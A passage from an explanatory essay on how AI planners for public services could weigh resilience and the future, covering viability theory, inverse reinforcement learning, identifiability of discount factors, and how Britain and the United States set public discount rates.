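But equal areas can represent very different harms. A total loss of water for just over seven months also comes to 720, and so does a 6% cut that takes 20 years to disappear. The first would empty the city, while many people would hardly notice the second. A planner should therefore convert lost service into lost welfare before adding it up.

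The area also misses ecological resilience. A grassland on the verge of turning into scrub may have recovered quickly from every past shock if those shocks were all small. And the formula describes one shock at a time, so a planner that uses it to compare investments must average over possible shocks, and again needs a list of them.

### Three ways to write resilience into the objective

A hypothetical water company has repair crews that also train new ones. It can rebuild its workforce to any size as long as it has at least 20 crews. Below that, emergencies take up all the crews' time, so nobody trains recruits and the number of crews falls. The worst shock the company plans for would remove half of its crews, so it needs at least 40 beforehand to be sure of recovering.

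The first approach adds a weighted term to the reward, as in W + λK, where K is now the number of crews. If a crew costs £200,000 a year and λ is £150,000, the planner keeps every crew whose ordinary work is worth more than £50,000. It may keep 60 crews or 30, depending on how busy a normal year is. The bonus for the 60th crew is the same as for the 40th, although the 40th can make the difference between recovery and collapse.

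A programmer could instead penalise the planner for having fewer than 40, but choosing the size of the penalty is difficult. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to respect limits, smooth penalties usually have to grow without bound to reproduce a strict limit exactly. Very large penalties also make learning noisier and can make the system overcautious.

A hard minimum forbids any plan with fewer than 40 crews, so the planner doesn't have to choose λ. It protects the company before the shock but is little use afterwards, when 20 crews remain and every available action breaks the rule. A permanent minimum makes no sense for stockpiles, because a planner that always had to keep £4bn of supplies in the epidemic reserve could not hand those supplies out in an epidemic.

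The third approach comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how to keep a changing system within limits. *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) applies it to lakes that farm fertiliser can turn murky. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one available course of action keeps the lake clear for the whole period of interest. A lake can be clear today and still lie outside the kernel if farmers cannot cut fertiliser use fast enough to keep it clear.

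After a disturbance, the lake may be murky for a while and then recover. Martin defines its resilience as the inverse of the lowest possible cost of restoring it, where the cost could be the number of years people live with murky water. Resilience is 1/5 if the best policy restores the lake in five years, and zero if no policy can restore it within the period. When several disturbances are possible, Martin uses the worst one.

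This approach requires the water company to have at least 40 crews before the shock and 20 after it, and then to rebuild. The planner may use its reserve in an emergency, as long as it can still replace the reserve afterward.

| Approach | Before the shock | After the shock | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted term | any number of crews, if the savings are large enough | rebuilds only if crews are worth their cost | λ |
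| Hard minimum | at least 40 | every option breaks the rule | the minimum |
| Viability | at least 40 | at least 20, then rebuilds | the shocks to survive and the time allowed for recovery |

Many plans usually meet the viability requirement, so the planner still needs a way to choose between them. De Lara (2017), in *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience*, suggests finding the strategies that bring the system back to an acceptable path and then picking the one with the lowest expected cost. The planner can use discounted welfare to choose among plans within the limit, but not to justify crossing it. This makes the choice of γ less dangerous, because even a very impatient planner would have to keep the 40 crews. However, the protection lasts only for the period of interest, as with any fixed planning horizon.

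Few real systems can be guaranteed to recover from everything. In *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics*, Rougé, Mathias and Deffuant replace the guarantee with a probability, the highest chance any strategy has of returning the system to a safe state within a given time. A planner could then be required to keep that chance above, say, 99%. Somebody would have to choose that threshold, and the planner would again need probabilities.

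AI researchers already use viability in small control problems. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) describes a simulated aircraft with two kinds of limit. Crossing a soft limit, such as a preferred altitude, is recoverable and only lowers the reward, while crossing a hard limit counts as physical failure. The controller is not allowed to take actions that look safe now but lead to a state where every further action breaks a hard limit.

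This is much harder for a health service or an economy, where nobody knows exactly which states are dead ends. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a large enough penalty for failure can keep a learning system approximately safe when the viable states are unknown, but the penalty is still difficult to set. De Lara concedes that his definition of resilience is so general that it is hard to turn into a working calculation.

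Viability theory also requires the decision-maker to specify shocks. De Lara's strictest version guarantees recovery only from those shocks. The best way around this is to list effects instead of causes. If the water company plans for losing half of its crews, the plan covers an epidemic, a strike, a rival employer and causes that nobody has thought of. It would not cover an unexpected effect, such as the loss of every map of the pipes.

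### Spare capacity and the Texas blackout

Recovery is hard to observe between disasters, so planners are likely to use a proxy such as spare capacity, which can rise without any improvement in recovery. Suppose a hospital has one backup generator with a 10% chance of failing, and adding a second, identical one doubles its spare capacity. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1%. If all of the 10% comes from a fuel line they share, the chance of losing both is still 10%.

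Something similar happened on a much larger scale in Texas in February 2021. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a winter storm iced up wind turbines and disrupted natural gas production and delivery, so gas-fired power stations ran short of fuel. At the worst point, operators had to cut off 20 gigawatts of demand, about a quarter of the usual peak. The blackout left 4.5 million customers without power, at least 57 people died, and the reported damage came to $195bn. If a planner had added gas-fired stations on the same pipelines, its capacity figures would have improved, but the extra stations might have prevented very little of this harm.

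Ruan and colleagues conclude that linking electricity, gas and heating is cheaper than building separate reserves because each system can use the others' idle capacity, but that the saving shrinks or disappears when the systems fail together. After Superstorm Sandy hit New York in 2012, the indirect damage that spread between sectors exceeded the direct damage.

Ordinary experience can also make extreme losses seem less likely than they are. Ruan and colleagues fitted two statistical distributions to the smaller three quarters of recorded power losses in American outages. Both distributions allowed for unusually large events but seriously underestimated the largest quarter of losses. A planner that sized its reserves from common outages would probably make the same error.

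None of these figures measures what resilience spending saves. The $195bn is the cost of a failure, and we don't know how much of it protecting the Texas grid would have prevented. If such a storm has a 2% chance of coming each year and better protection would halve the damage, the protection saves an average of about $2bn a year. With a 10% chance, it saves almost $10bn. The case for spending $5bn a year therefore depends on how likely such a storm is, which a changing climate makes harder to estimate. Comparing protected and unprotected equipment in the same storm would give better evidence of how much damage the spending prevents, though not of how often storms will come.

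Testing performance directly would make the proxy harder to game. According to Woods, some companies that run large computer systems deliberately cause small failures during normal operation and study how well their staff detect the problem, coordinate and recover. Examiners could judge a planner on similar surprise exercises instead of on its stocks. Exercises cost money and disrupt services, and a planner might still learn to do well only in the kinds its examiners choose.

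### How much resilience is enough?

Critics can object that the demand for resilience has no natural limit, because any system could always be better prepared for a larger shock or for one that nobody has listed. Each extra reserve takes money from present patients or customers, so a planner that treated resilience as an overriding duty could impoverish people to protect them from increasingly unlikely dangers.

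The defenders' best reply is that they are asking for sufficient capacity rather than as much as possible. Woods accepts that all resources are finite and asks only for enough graceful extensibility to control the risk of saturation. Viability theory provides a definite stopping point. Once the water company has the 40 crews it needs to recover from the shock it has planned for, the constraint gives it no reason to hire a 41st. A weighted term has no such stopping point, because λ gives the same weight to the hundredth crew as to the first.

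This answers the objection that the demand is endless, but the stopping point depends on how large a shock someone chose to plan for. The company would need to start with 80 crews to have 20 left after losing three quarters of them, and with 200 to have 20 left after losing 90%. Engineers can estimate that 20 crews are enough to rebuild, but they cannot use engineering to decide how large a loss the company ought to survive.

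The planner can at least show what each level of protection costs. At £200,000 a year per crew, going from 40 crews to 80 would cost £8m a year, less the value of any useful work the extra crews did in normal times. Customers could then judge whether they would pay that much to be able to recover from losing three quarters of the crews instead of half.

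## Learning the weights from people's choices

The water company could ask its customers that question, or it could look at what people already do. Households buy storage tanks, engineers choose which valve to repair first, and hospital managers keep some beds free. Many AI researchers would have a planner infer its objective from choices like these instead of having an official set γ, λ or a minimum number of crews.

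One argument for learning the weights from people's choices is that designers often misstate what they want. A planner rewarded for yearly beef production can ruin a grassland while doing exactly what its designer asked. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that even a perfect optimiser can do only as well as its objective allows, and that a poor match between rewards and people's interests could cause financial losses or deaths.

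Values also differ from place to place. Grid operators may care about reliability, cybersecurity and the environment at once, and Sahu, Venkataramanan and Macwan (2025), in *ARM-IRL*, doubt that a single cost formula can always capture such preferences. An operator who keeps a spare line free on windy evenings may be following a rule learned over decades but never put into words, so no official formula would include it.

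Copying what people did in the past would not be enough, because a planner facing an unprecedented epidemic would have nothing to copy. It needs to know what people were trying to achieve, so that it can work out what would serve them in new circumstances. (Whether people's preferences deserve that authority is a separate question from whether a planner can learn them.)

### Inverse reinforcement learning

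Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it. Sahu and colleagues describe a simple version:

1. Write down the Markov decision process, including the discount factor γ, but leave out the reward.
2. Record what an expert does in each state.
3. Assume that the expert's policy is the best one for some unknown reward.
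4. Assume that this reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as patients treated and doses in stock.
5. Add up each feature over time under the expert's policy, discounting later amounts by γ.
6. Search for weights that give the expert's policy at least as high a score as any other.

The discount factor enters at the fifth step and affects everything the planner learns. Suppose a manager gives up 10 treatments now to have 100 more doses in ten years. With γ = 0.99 and yearly steps, those doses count as about 90, so the manager must think a dose is worth at least a ninth of a treatment. With γ = 0.8, they count as about 11, so the manager must think a dose is worth at least nine tenths of a treatment.

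Many sets of weights pass the sixth step. Setting every weight to zero always passes, because all policies then score the same. Some methods choose the weights that make the expert's policy outscore the others by the widest margin, and others start from a prior guess about which weights are plausible. A third approach assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, so how often they choose an action shows how strongly they prefer it.

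### Learning from comparisons

A planner can also learn from people's judgements of other people's behaviour, or of a machine's. A person looks at two short stretches of activity, called segments, and says which is better. The usual method then works as follows:

1. Guess a reward for each step, and add up the rewards in each segment as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.
2. Turn the difference between the totals, d, into the probability that the person prefers the first segment, 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.
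3. Adjust the guessed rewards until the recorded answers are as likely as possible.

If each segment lasts only one step, its total is just r₀ and γ has no effect, so people's answers cannot show how patient they are, however many they give. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of the method, in training large language models, had one-step segments.

With longer segments, the totals depend on γ, but they still ignore what happens after the segment ends. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit with a car that scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. The first has the higher total because only the second has touched the wall. For the same reason, a year in which a minister empties the epidemic reserve to treat more patients would score higher than a year spent refilling it.

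Knox and colleagues instead score a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones, including their expected later effects. They recruited people online to compare routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid, with a reward of 50 for reaching the destination and a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep. The regret model predicted people's answers better than total reward did and led to better routes. But it assumes that people can recognise a good decision. That is reasonable for a delivery route but much less so for a 50-year reserve.

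### A resilience measure learned from experts

Sahu and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning directly to resilience. Engineers often combine several measures of a network's resilience using fixed weights. *ARM-IRL* instead lets the weights depend on the time and on the state of the network:

R(t, s) = Σ wᵢ(t, s) Rᵢ(t, s)

Each Rᵢ is a separate measure, such as response time or cost, and wᵢ is its weight at time t in state s.

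The researchers simulated a standard test network for local electricity distribution, with eight switches that could redirect power when lines failed. A communication network of six or eight routers carried data and commands. The system had to reroute data during an attack on a router, restore power to critical customers after up to three line failures, or do both together. In the combined task, an attack could block the command to move a switch.

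The researchers used an adversarial method that trains two neural networks together. One chooses actions, and the other learns to distinguish them from the expert's. The researchers then extract a reward from the second network. On the eight-router network, this method gave its best results after 30,000 recorded steps, while another method, which imitates experts without recovering a usable reward, needed almost 300,000. In the combined task, after training on 150,000 steps, the adversarial method reached the goal in fewer steps than the expert. The learned reward rose as more critical customers regained power, and it was higher for routes that avoided a router when that router was losing more data.

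However, the "experts" were algorithms. One sent data to whichever neighbouring router was losing the least, and the other searched for a sequence of switch changes that would reconnect customers. *ARM-IRL* is good evidence that a planner can learn a useful resilience measure from consistent behaviour in a simulator, but it does not show that the method can learn what human operators value. Counting steps to recovery could not show this either, because a fast recovery may sacrifice something the operators care about. Sahu and colleagues suggest using utilities' historical records or asking operators directly. Even then, the method would take γ as given, and the tasks end when the network recovers, so they provide no information about distant years.

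### Patience, risk and expectations

The epidemic reserve shows why the weight on the future is so hard to infer. Suppose we learn that an official would pay at most £2.5bn to prevent a possible £100bn loss in year 50. If the official values the reserve at its expected saving, that figure is the chance of an epidemic, multiplied by the weight on year 50, multiplied by £100bn. Many combinations fit, including these:

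| Discount rates | Chance of an epidemic that the official must have in mind |
|---|---|
| No discounting | 2.5% |
| Social insurance rates | 4.8% |
| Standard rates | 10% |
| A constant 5.5% | 36% |

The differences matter when the evidence changes. If scientists convince everybody that the chance is 10%, an official using the standard rates will still pay only up to £2.5bn, but one using the social insurance rates will now pay up to £5.2bn and so support the £4bn reserve.

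The same problem arises outside epidemics. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares models of waiting from economics, psychology, biology and machine learning. In all of them, a reward is worth waiting for as long as it grows faster than the person discounts it. Behaviour depends on the difference between those two rates, so someone who expects slower growth looks the same as someone who is less patient. Someone close to subsistence may also appear to have a very high discount rate because they cannot go without while they wait.

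A risk of losing the reward has the same effect. Suppose a person discounts at 2% a year and thinks there is a 3% chance each year that a promised payment will be cancelled. That person will act as if the discount rate were about 5%. If a planner copies the 5% and also includes the risk of cancellation in its transition probabilities, it counts the risk twice. At 2%, £10bn received in 50 years is worth £3.7bn today, but at 5% it is worth only £0.9bn.

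Uncertainty about such risks can make a consistent person look inconsistent. Tannira and Bettencourt show that averaging over possible constant risks, like averaging over discount rates, makes the effective discount rate fall with delay and can produce hyperbolic discounting. This pattern may partly reflect people's beliefs about the world, although psychologists often treat it as a fact about preferences.

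### What unlimited data would leave open

More data would not solve the problem. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, and researchers have proved that rewards and discount factors are often not identifiable.

An official decides each year what to do about a reserve that is either empty or full. The official can build up an empty reserve or spend the money on treatment, and can keep a full reserve or release it to patients. Over many years, the official chooses each option half the time in each state. If choices depend on values in the same way as in the comparison method, every row below fits this behaviour perfectly.

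| Explanation | γ | Build | Treat | Keep | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient | 0.9 | −9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Impatient | 0.5 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An indifferent official doesn't care what happens. For a patient official, building costs 9 now and improves next year's position by 10, which is worth 9 today. An impatient official cares much less about next year but also finds building less costly. If a donor offered to pay half the cost of building for one year only, the indifferent official would still build half the time. The patient official would build 99% of the time, and the impatient official 92%.

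Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the general formula behind the table. The observer knows γ, the transition probabilities, the amount of randomness in the person's choices (η), and how often the person takes each action a in each state s, written π(a|s). The rewards that fit are then

R(s, a) = η log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and v(s) is the value of being in state s. But v can be any function, and each one gives a different reward. If there are n states with k actions in each, the observer needs n × k rewards but has only n × (k − 1) independent frequencies, so one number per state remains undetermined. The impatient row shows that the observer may not be able to infer γ from behaviour either.

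Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the data would lead the planner to different actions. For example, a planner with γ = 0.9 that faced the same choices as the official could use either the indifferent or the patient row.

A government might prefer to learn what people value and then apply its own discount factor, but the ambiguity makes this unreliable. With γ = 0.99, the planner has no reason to build under the rewards in the indifferent row, while building is better than treating by 0.9 under those in the patient row. With γ = 0.5, building is worse than treating by 4 under the patient row's rewards. The planner cannot simply keep the learned rewards and replace γ, because the observer used the old γ to infer them.

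Comparisons can do better under strong assumptions. Knox and colleagues suppose that people repeatedly compare every possible pair of segments of a given length, and that their answers follow the regret model. Any reward and discount factor that fit the answers will then have the same best policies as the true pair, even if the observer doesn't know γ. But the fitted γ may be wrong, and the guarantee applies only to the environment in which people gave their answers.

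The simpler model based on totals can fail even with unlimited answers. Without discounting, adding the same amount to the reward at every step does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but it can change which policy is best in a task that may end early. For example, a vehicle that loses 1 at each step will hurry to its destination, but one that gains 1 at each step will avoid arriving. For a planner, the same constant would set the value of one more year of civilisation, and so determine how much the planner should sacrifice to prevent extinction.

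### People who change their minds

Most of this work assumes that people discount with a constant γ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who don't. In its example, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t). Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit at the step after that is 30.

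Before the person joins, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. A minister might likewise approve an epidemic reserve for next year and cancel it when payment is due.

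Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows how the person discounts, which of these three types the person is, how random the choices are and how actions affect the world. They consider tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. Even with this information, in almost any such task, some reward other than the person's true one fits the behaviour equally well but has different best policies for a planner with a constant γ, so the planner can't tell from behaviour alone which policies are best. The exception is a planner whose γ equals the person's weight on the next step, which is 0.5 in the gym example. But if the person's discounting isn't constant, even that planner can go wrong in some tasks.

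This is awkward for public planning, because a government would normally want its planner to use a constant γ and stick to its plans, while the people the planner learns from may do neither. The theorems prove that misleading rewards exist, but not that a learning method would often select them. Researchers who know which rewards are plausible could rule out some of the misleading ones.

### Comparing people and settings

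One remedy is to observe people who want the same things but have different discount factors. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who knows both discount factors can determine the rewards, except for a constant added to all of them, if the two decision problems differ enough. For example, a second official with γ = 0.5 would build half the time under the indifferent rewards but only 2% of the time under the patient rewards. Observing the same rewards in two different environments, such as towns with different flood risks, can work equally well.

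The proof uses known discount factors to find the rewards, so it doesn't help an observer find the discount factors. It also requires both people to have the same rewards, which conflicts with the argument that planners should learn because values differ from place to place.

Small differences in patience are also hard to detect. If building reduces this year's reward by 9.9 and improves next year's position by 10, an official with γ = 0.99 builds 50% of the time and one with γ = 0.98 builds 47.5%. An observer would need roughly 3,000 decisions from each to be fairly confident that they differed. Yet a reward 50 years away keeps 61% of its weight with γ = 0.99 and only 36% with γ = 0.98.

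### Exclusion restrictions

Econometricians study the same problem in models of repeated choice. In 2002, Magnac and Thesmar showed that, without further assumptions, a researcher can assume any discount factor and still find a set of rewards that fits people's choices perfectly. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) reports that researchers therefore usually pick a plausible figure such as 0.95, even though estimates vary considerably between populations and kinds of choice.

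A better approach is to find something that changes what people expect to get later without changing what they get now. Economists call the assumption that it has no immediate effect an exclusion restriction. For example, a textbook's resale price next year doesn't affect how much a student enjoys it this term. If students are more willing to buy the book when they expect a higher resale price, the size of that increase shows how much they care about next year. Other researchers have used regulations that change the future costs of green technology, and the expected quality of games not yet released for a console.

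In the official's case, suppose an announcement raises next year's benefit from a full reserve from 10 to 12 and changes nothing today. If the chance of building rises from 50% to 86%, the value of building relative to treating has risen by 1.8. Dividing this by the 2-point increase in next year's benefit gives γ = 0.9.

The answer is less clear when the effects last longer than a year. Suppose the announcement instead makes building worth 4 more next year and 4 less the year after. The change in value today is 4γ − 4γ². If we infer from people's behaviour that this change equals 0.64, γ could be 0.2 or 0.8.

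Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction generally narrows γ to a set of separate values, which may contain more than one. For some problems, such as when to replace a worn-out machine, it gives a single value. They can guarantee that the set is finite only by leaving out values close to 1, which matter most for public planning. The method also depends on assumptions about the random influences on people's choices. With almost no such assumptions, every γ between 0 and 1 remains possible.

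Magnac and Thesmar proposed a different restriction, which does give a single γ. It requires two situations in which an artificial comparison between sequences of choices has the same value. Abbring and Daljord doubt that researchers will often find a natural event that meets this condition.

Present bias makes the estimates much less reliable. In a common model, people multiply all payoffs after today by a present-bias factor and then apply an ordinary discount factor for each step. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that exclusion restrictions usually narrow the two factors to a finite number of pairs. In simulations, however, they could estimate the product of the factors precisely but not each factor separately.

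The product of the present-bias factor and the yearly discount factor may be all a researcher needs to predict a choice between this year and next, but it is nearly useless for a long-term plan. Factors of 0.7 and 0.97 have a product of about 0.68, and so do factors of 1 and 0.68. The first pair gives year 50 about 15% of today's weight, while the second gives it less than a hundred-millionth.

Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for preference reversals instead. Some people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but also prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Others pay to restrict their future choices, for instance by locking up savings, which suggests they expect to change their minds. Such evidence separates present bias from ordinary impatience more directly.

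### Varying delay and risk separately

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by changing one thing at a time. They can tell people the chance of a reward and vary only its date, then fix the date and vary only the chance. Varying the amounts as well would help separate people's patience from the tendency to value extra money less as they get richer.

We could distinguish two of the explanations for the £2.5bn valuation by also asking the official how much protection against an epidemic in year 10 would be worth. Suppose the official thinks that epidemic would be as likely and costly as one in year 50. An official who uses the standard rates and expects a 10% chance would pay £7.4bn, while one who uses the social insurance rates and expects a 4.8% chance would pay £4.1bn. The chance of an epidemic changes an official's year-10 and year-50 valuations by the same proportion, so the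 ratio between them depends only on the discount rates.

This works only if people accept the experimenter's description. An official who thinks medicine will have brought epidemics under control by year 50 will give a low figure for that year, and the experimenter will mistake this optimism for impatience. Asking people separately what they expect would help but would add another source of error.

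### Effects beyond a lifetime

These remedies work best when people make similar decisions many times and see the results. Comparing people with different discount factors is easy in a simulator, where a programmer can set γ, but nobody has an independent measure of a real person's weight on the next century. Comparing environments is practical for floods or power cuts over a few decades, but not over a century, because the method requires known transition probabilities and nobody knows how today's decisions will change the chances of events so far ahead.

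An exclusion restriction is possible in at least one market. Giglio and colleagues studied British and Singaporean homes, where the length of a lease affects only who can use the home later, not the living space it offers today. But the 2.6% discount rate they inferred combines buyers' patience with their expectations about rents and risk, and some buyers may care only about the resale price. The rate also concerns private property, and people might weigh protection for strangers differently.

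Experiments can describe delays of any length, but participants will not be alive to receive a reward in a hundred years, so most of their answers about such delays must be hypothetical. An experimenter could make the choice real by offering to give £100 to a charity now or to put a larger sum in trust for it until 2126. Participants would then have to judge whether the trust would survive, so their choices would again mix patience with judgments about risk.

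A planner can still learn a good deal from people without learning how much they discount the future. One-step comparisons don't depend on γ, so they reveal nothing about it, but they can be interpreted without knowing it. People can say whether a week without water is worse than a week without power, or how many delayed operations would be as bad as either. The questions would have to make clear that everything afterwards is the same, since people otherwise tend to take later effects into account. The answers could supply the rewards for each year, but the weight on distant years would have to come from somewhere else.

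## Setting the weights by public decision

Governments already choose a weight for distant years when they publish a discount rate for public projects, and they could do the same for AI planners. The main argument for leaving the choice to governments is that the weights determine who bears a burden. If a planner moves £4bn from treatment to an epidemic reserve, some of today's patients lose care so that other people will be safer in 50 years. Measuring how willing people are to wait for benefits cannot show whether that is fair to the patients. In a democracy, they can reasonably expect to know who made the choice and to have some way of getting it changed.

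A programmer can cancel the reserve by lowering the discount factor γ from 0.995 to 0.95, and nobody outside the project need ever know. If a public body publishes the weight instead, outsiders can examine it, object to it and press for a correction when the evidence changes.

A single published rate also stops one agency from approving a project while another rejects a better one. Suppose a health agency discounts at 1.5% and a transport agency at 3.5%, and both are considering safe projects that cost £1m and pay off in 40 years. The health agency will approve a project that returns £1.9m, while the transport agency will reject one that returns £3.9m. Moving £1m from health to transport would leave the public £2m better off in year 40.

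British practice is less consistent than this. Freeman and Groom found a rate of 0.5% for personal injury compensation and 1.7% for public pensions, while regulated utilities use a private cost of capital. Nationalising a water company would therefore change its discount rate even if its pipes stayed the same. Some of these differences are justified. The 0.5%, for example, reflects what an injured person could expect to earn by investing the compensation. But as far as Freeman and Groom could tell, separate teams choose the rates without a shared view of what the rates are for. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion from November 2026, health economists were unsure what principle lies behind the rate used by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service. An AI planner serving several agencies would need clearer instructions.

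### Numbers, limits, procedures and single cases

A public body can set a number, such as a discount rate of 3%. Auditors can check it easily, and a planner can apply it to thousands of decisions. But a rate alone would let the water company cut its repair crews whenever the savings looked large enough.

Setting a limit prevents that. A regulator could require the company to keep enough crews to recover from losing half of them, which means at least 40. Most people would find this easier to debate than a discount rate. The regulator also doesn't have to guess λ, the weight on reserve capacity, because the planner can work it out from the limit. If the 40th crew costs £150,000 a year more than its ordinary work is worth, λ must be at least £150,000 to justify keeping it. Freeman and Groom support a similar method for biodiversity, in which the government takes its legal targets as given and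 works out a price for damage from the cost of meeting them.

A procedure settles who may change the weights, what evidence they must consider and how often they must review the weights. It doesn't guarantee good weights, but it gives people who dislike the current ones a way to challenge them. Alternatively, ministers can decide case by case, comparing a few complete plans and choosing one. This suits decisions about a nuclear waste store better than those of a planner that schedules repairs every hour.

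British guidance combines several of these. The Treasury sets a national discount rate. Freeman and Groom recommend that it also decide on any exceptions and judge the largest and most distant projects by their full effect on welfare. If the correct rate is 2.7%, for example, using 3% undervalues a benefit 100 years away by 25% and one 200 years away by 44%.

Ministers also keep the final decision. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), the Green Book is not "an algorithm or a formula for making decisions", and ministers may weigh benefits that nobody can price. An AI planner that maximised a sum discounted at the Green Book's 3% rate would turn the guidance into such a formula. That rate would then have much more influence over what happens, because the planner would ignore anything its programmers had left out.

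### How Britain changed its rate

The British change began when local and regional authorities complained that the Treasury's methods held back investment outside London and the south-east. The Treasury found no conclusive evidence that the methods favoured particular regions, but accepted that the discount rate might disadvantage "transformational" projects, whose benefits can take decades to arrive. It promised an independent review.

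Under the terms set out in HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025), Freeman and Groom had full authority over what they published, and the Treasury could accept or reject their recommendations. Officials met them monthly but promised not to use the meetings to influence the findings. Freeman and Groom had also co-written the previous review, after which the Treasury kept the discount rate at 3.5%.

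The reviewers held seven online panels with 20 academics and met officials from 20 departments and other public bodies. They also ran a survey that anybody could answer, although they publicised it mainly to academics. Of the 404 people who opened it, 112 answered at least one question and 69 answered at least 20. Over 90% of respondents had their highest qualification in economics, finance or accounting. Freeman held a workshop to hear from people in other fields, but the reviewers did not ask a representative sample of the public. This is a weakness, because δ, the rate of pure time preference, is partly an ethical choice, and economists have no special authority over that choice.

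Outside groups challenged the weights. *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, by CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, called for a δ of zero so that future generations' welfare would not count for less. IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* describes how a group of actuaries studied whether appraisals properly reflect resilience and effects on later generations. Freeman and Groom used the actuaries' report as part of their evidence but kept δ at 0.5%.

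They also recommended ending a practice that had made this disagreement visible. Since 2008, departments with very long-term projects had calculated results twice, with δ at 0.5% and at zero. Freeman and Groom thought that guidance should give one answer, and that departments should instead list the undiscounted costs and benefits over time so that people could discuss fairness separately.

A planner needs one rate to act consistently, but dropping the second calculation hides how much a decision can depend on δ. At the recommended standard rates, the epidemic reserve's £10bn saving is worth £2.5bn today, too little to justify a reserve costing £3bn. With δ at zero, it would be worth £3.2bn, which is enough. An AI planner could easily calculate both figures and still act on only one of them.

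The complaint about transformational projects had a mixed result. Of the 74 people who answered the survey's question about these projects, 57% opposed a special discount rate and 27% favoured one. CETEx also opposed a special rate, preferring a lower rate for everything. Freeman and Groom agreed that such projects should not have their own rate, but their review led to a lower rate for all standard projects.

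The Treasury announced the cut from 3.5% to 3% in September 2026, saying it would give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing", according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the October Budget. Ministers accepted most of the review's recommendations and promised to review the rate every five years, the University of York reported. The process began under the Starmer government, which had ended earlier in 2026, according to the label on a progress report on HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025*.

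A lower discount rate doesn't create money, although ministers presented the cut as part of a plan to boost investment. Most departments choose projects within fixed government budgets, so Freeman and Groom call a change in the rate a zero-sum game. Suppose a department can afford only one of two £100m projects. A road scheme returns £150m in five years, and a flood defence returns £330m in 30 years.

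| Discount rate | Road scheme is worth today | Flood defence is worth today | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | £126m | £118m | Road scheme |
| 3% | £129m | £136m | Flood defence |

The cut in the discount rate helps the people protected by the flood defence, but the road's users lose their scheme. Those users are unlikely to have followed a consultation on discounting, so the people most affected by a public decision about the rate may not notice it.

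### The Chagos payments

A lower discount rate raises the reported cost of long-term commitments as well as the value of long-term benefits. In 2025 Britain agreed to transfer the Chagos Islands to Mauritius and pay to use a military base there for 99 years. Days after the Treasury announced the new rate, the Conservative MP Alex Burghart asked how it would affect the total cost. In the exchange, published as UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), Uma Kumaran replied for the Foreign Office that only the rate used to calculate the payments' present value had changed. Kumaran did not give a new total, but said the payments were still forecast to be worth £101m a year in today's money.

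We can estimate the effect by assuming that Britain pays exactly £101m every year. The payments total £10bn before discounting. Their present value is £2.9bn on the old schedule of rates and £3.3bn on the one Freeman and Groom recommended, an increase of about 15%.

Critics could present this as a £400m rise in the cost of the deal, although taxpayers would pay no more. The old, lower figure came from a rate that the Treasury now considers too high, so it was no more accurate. The yearly payments are easier to interpret than either total. An AI planner should therefore report its costs and benefits year by year alongside any present value. Otherwise, people may mistake a change in the weights for a change in the costs or benefits themselves.

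### Rates that change with governments

American discount rates have changed more abruptly. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on assessing regulations, told agencies in 2003 to calculate results at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate was the average return on ten-year government bonds over 30 years, after inflation, and was meant for regulations that reduce consumption. The 7% rate was an estimate of the return on private capital and was meant for regulations that displace investment. In 2023 the office repeated the bond calculation with newer data and a small inflation adjustment, which lowered the 3% rate to 2%. It also dropped the 7% rate.

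In early 2025, Donald Trump issued an executive order that revoked the new circular and reinstated the old one. Freeman and Groom report that the order also cancelled the companion guidance containing the 1.1% risk premium. When they published their review in June 2026, the 3% and 7% rates were in force again, so American agencies were using rates based on economic data from 2003 or earlier.

A regulation that costs $3bn now and is expected to save $10bn in year 50 would have passed under the 2023 discount rate of 2%, at which the saving is worth $3.7bn today. It would fail under both of the rates that replaced it, because the saving is worth $2.3bn at 3% and $0.3bn at 7%.

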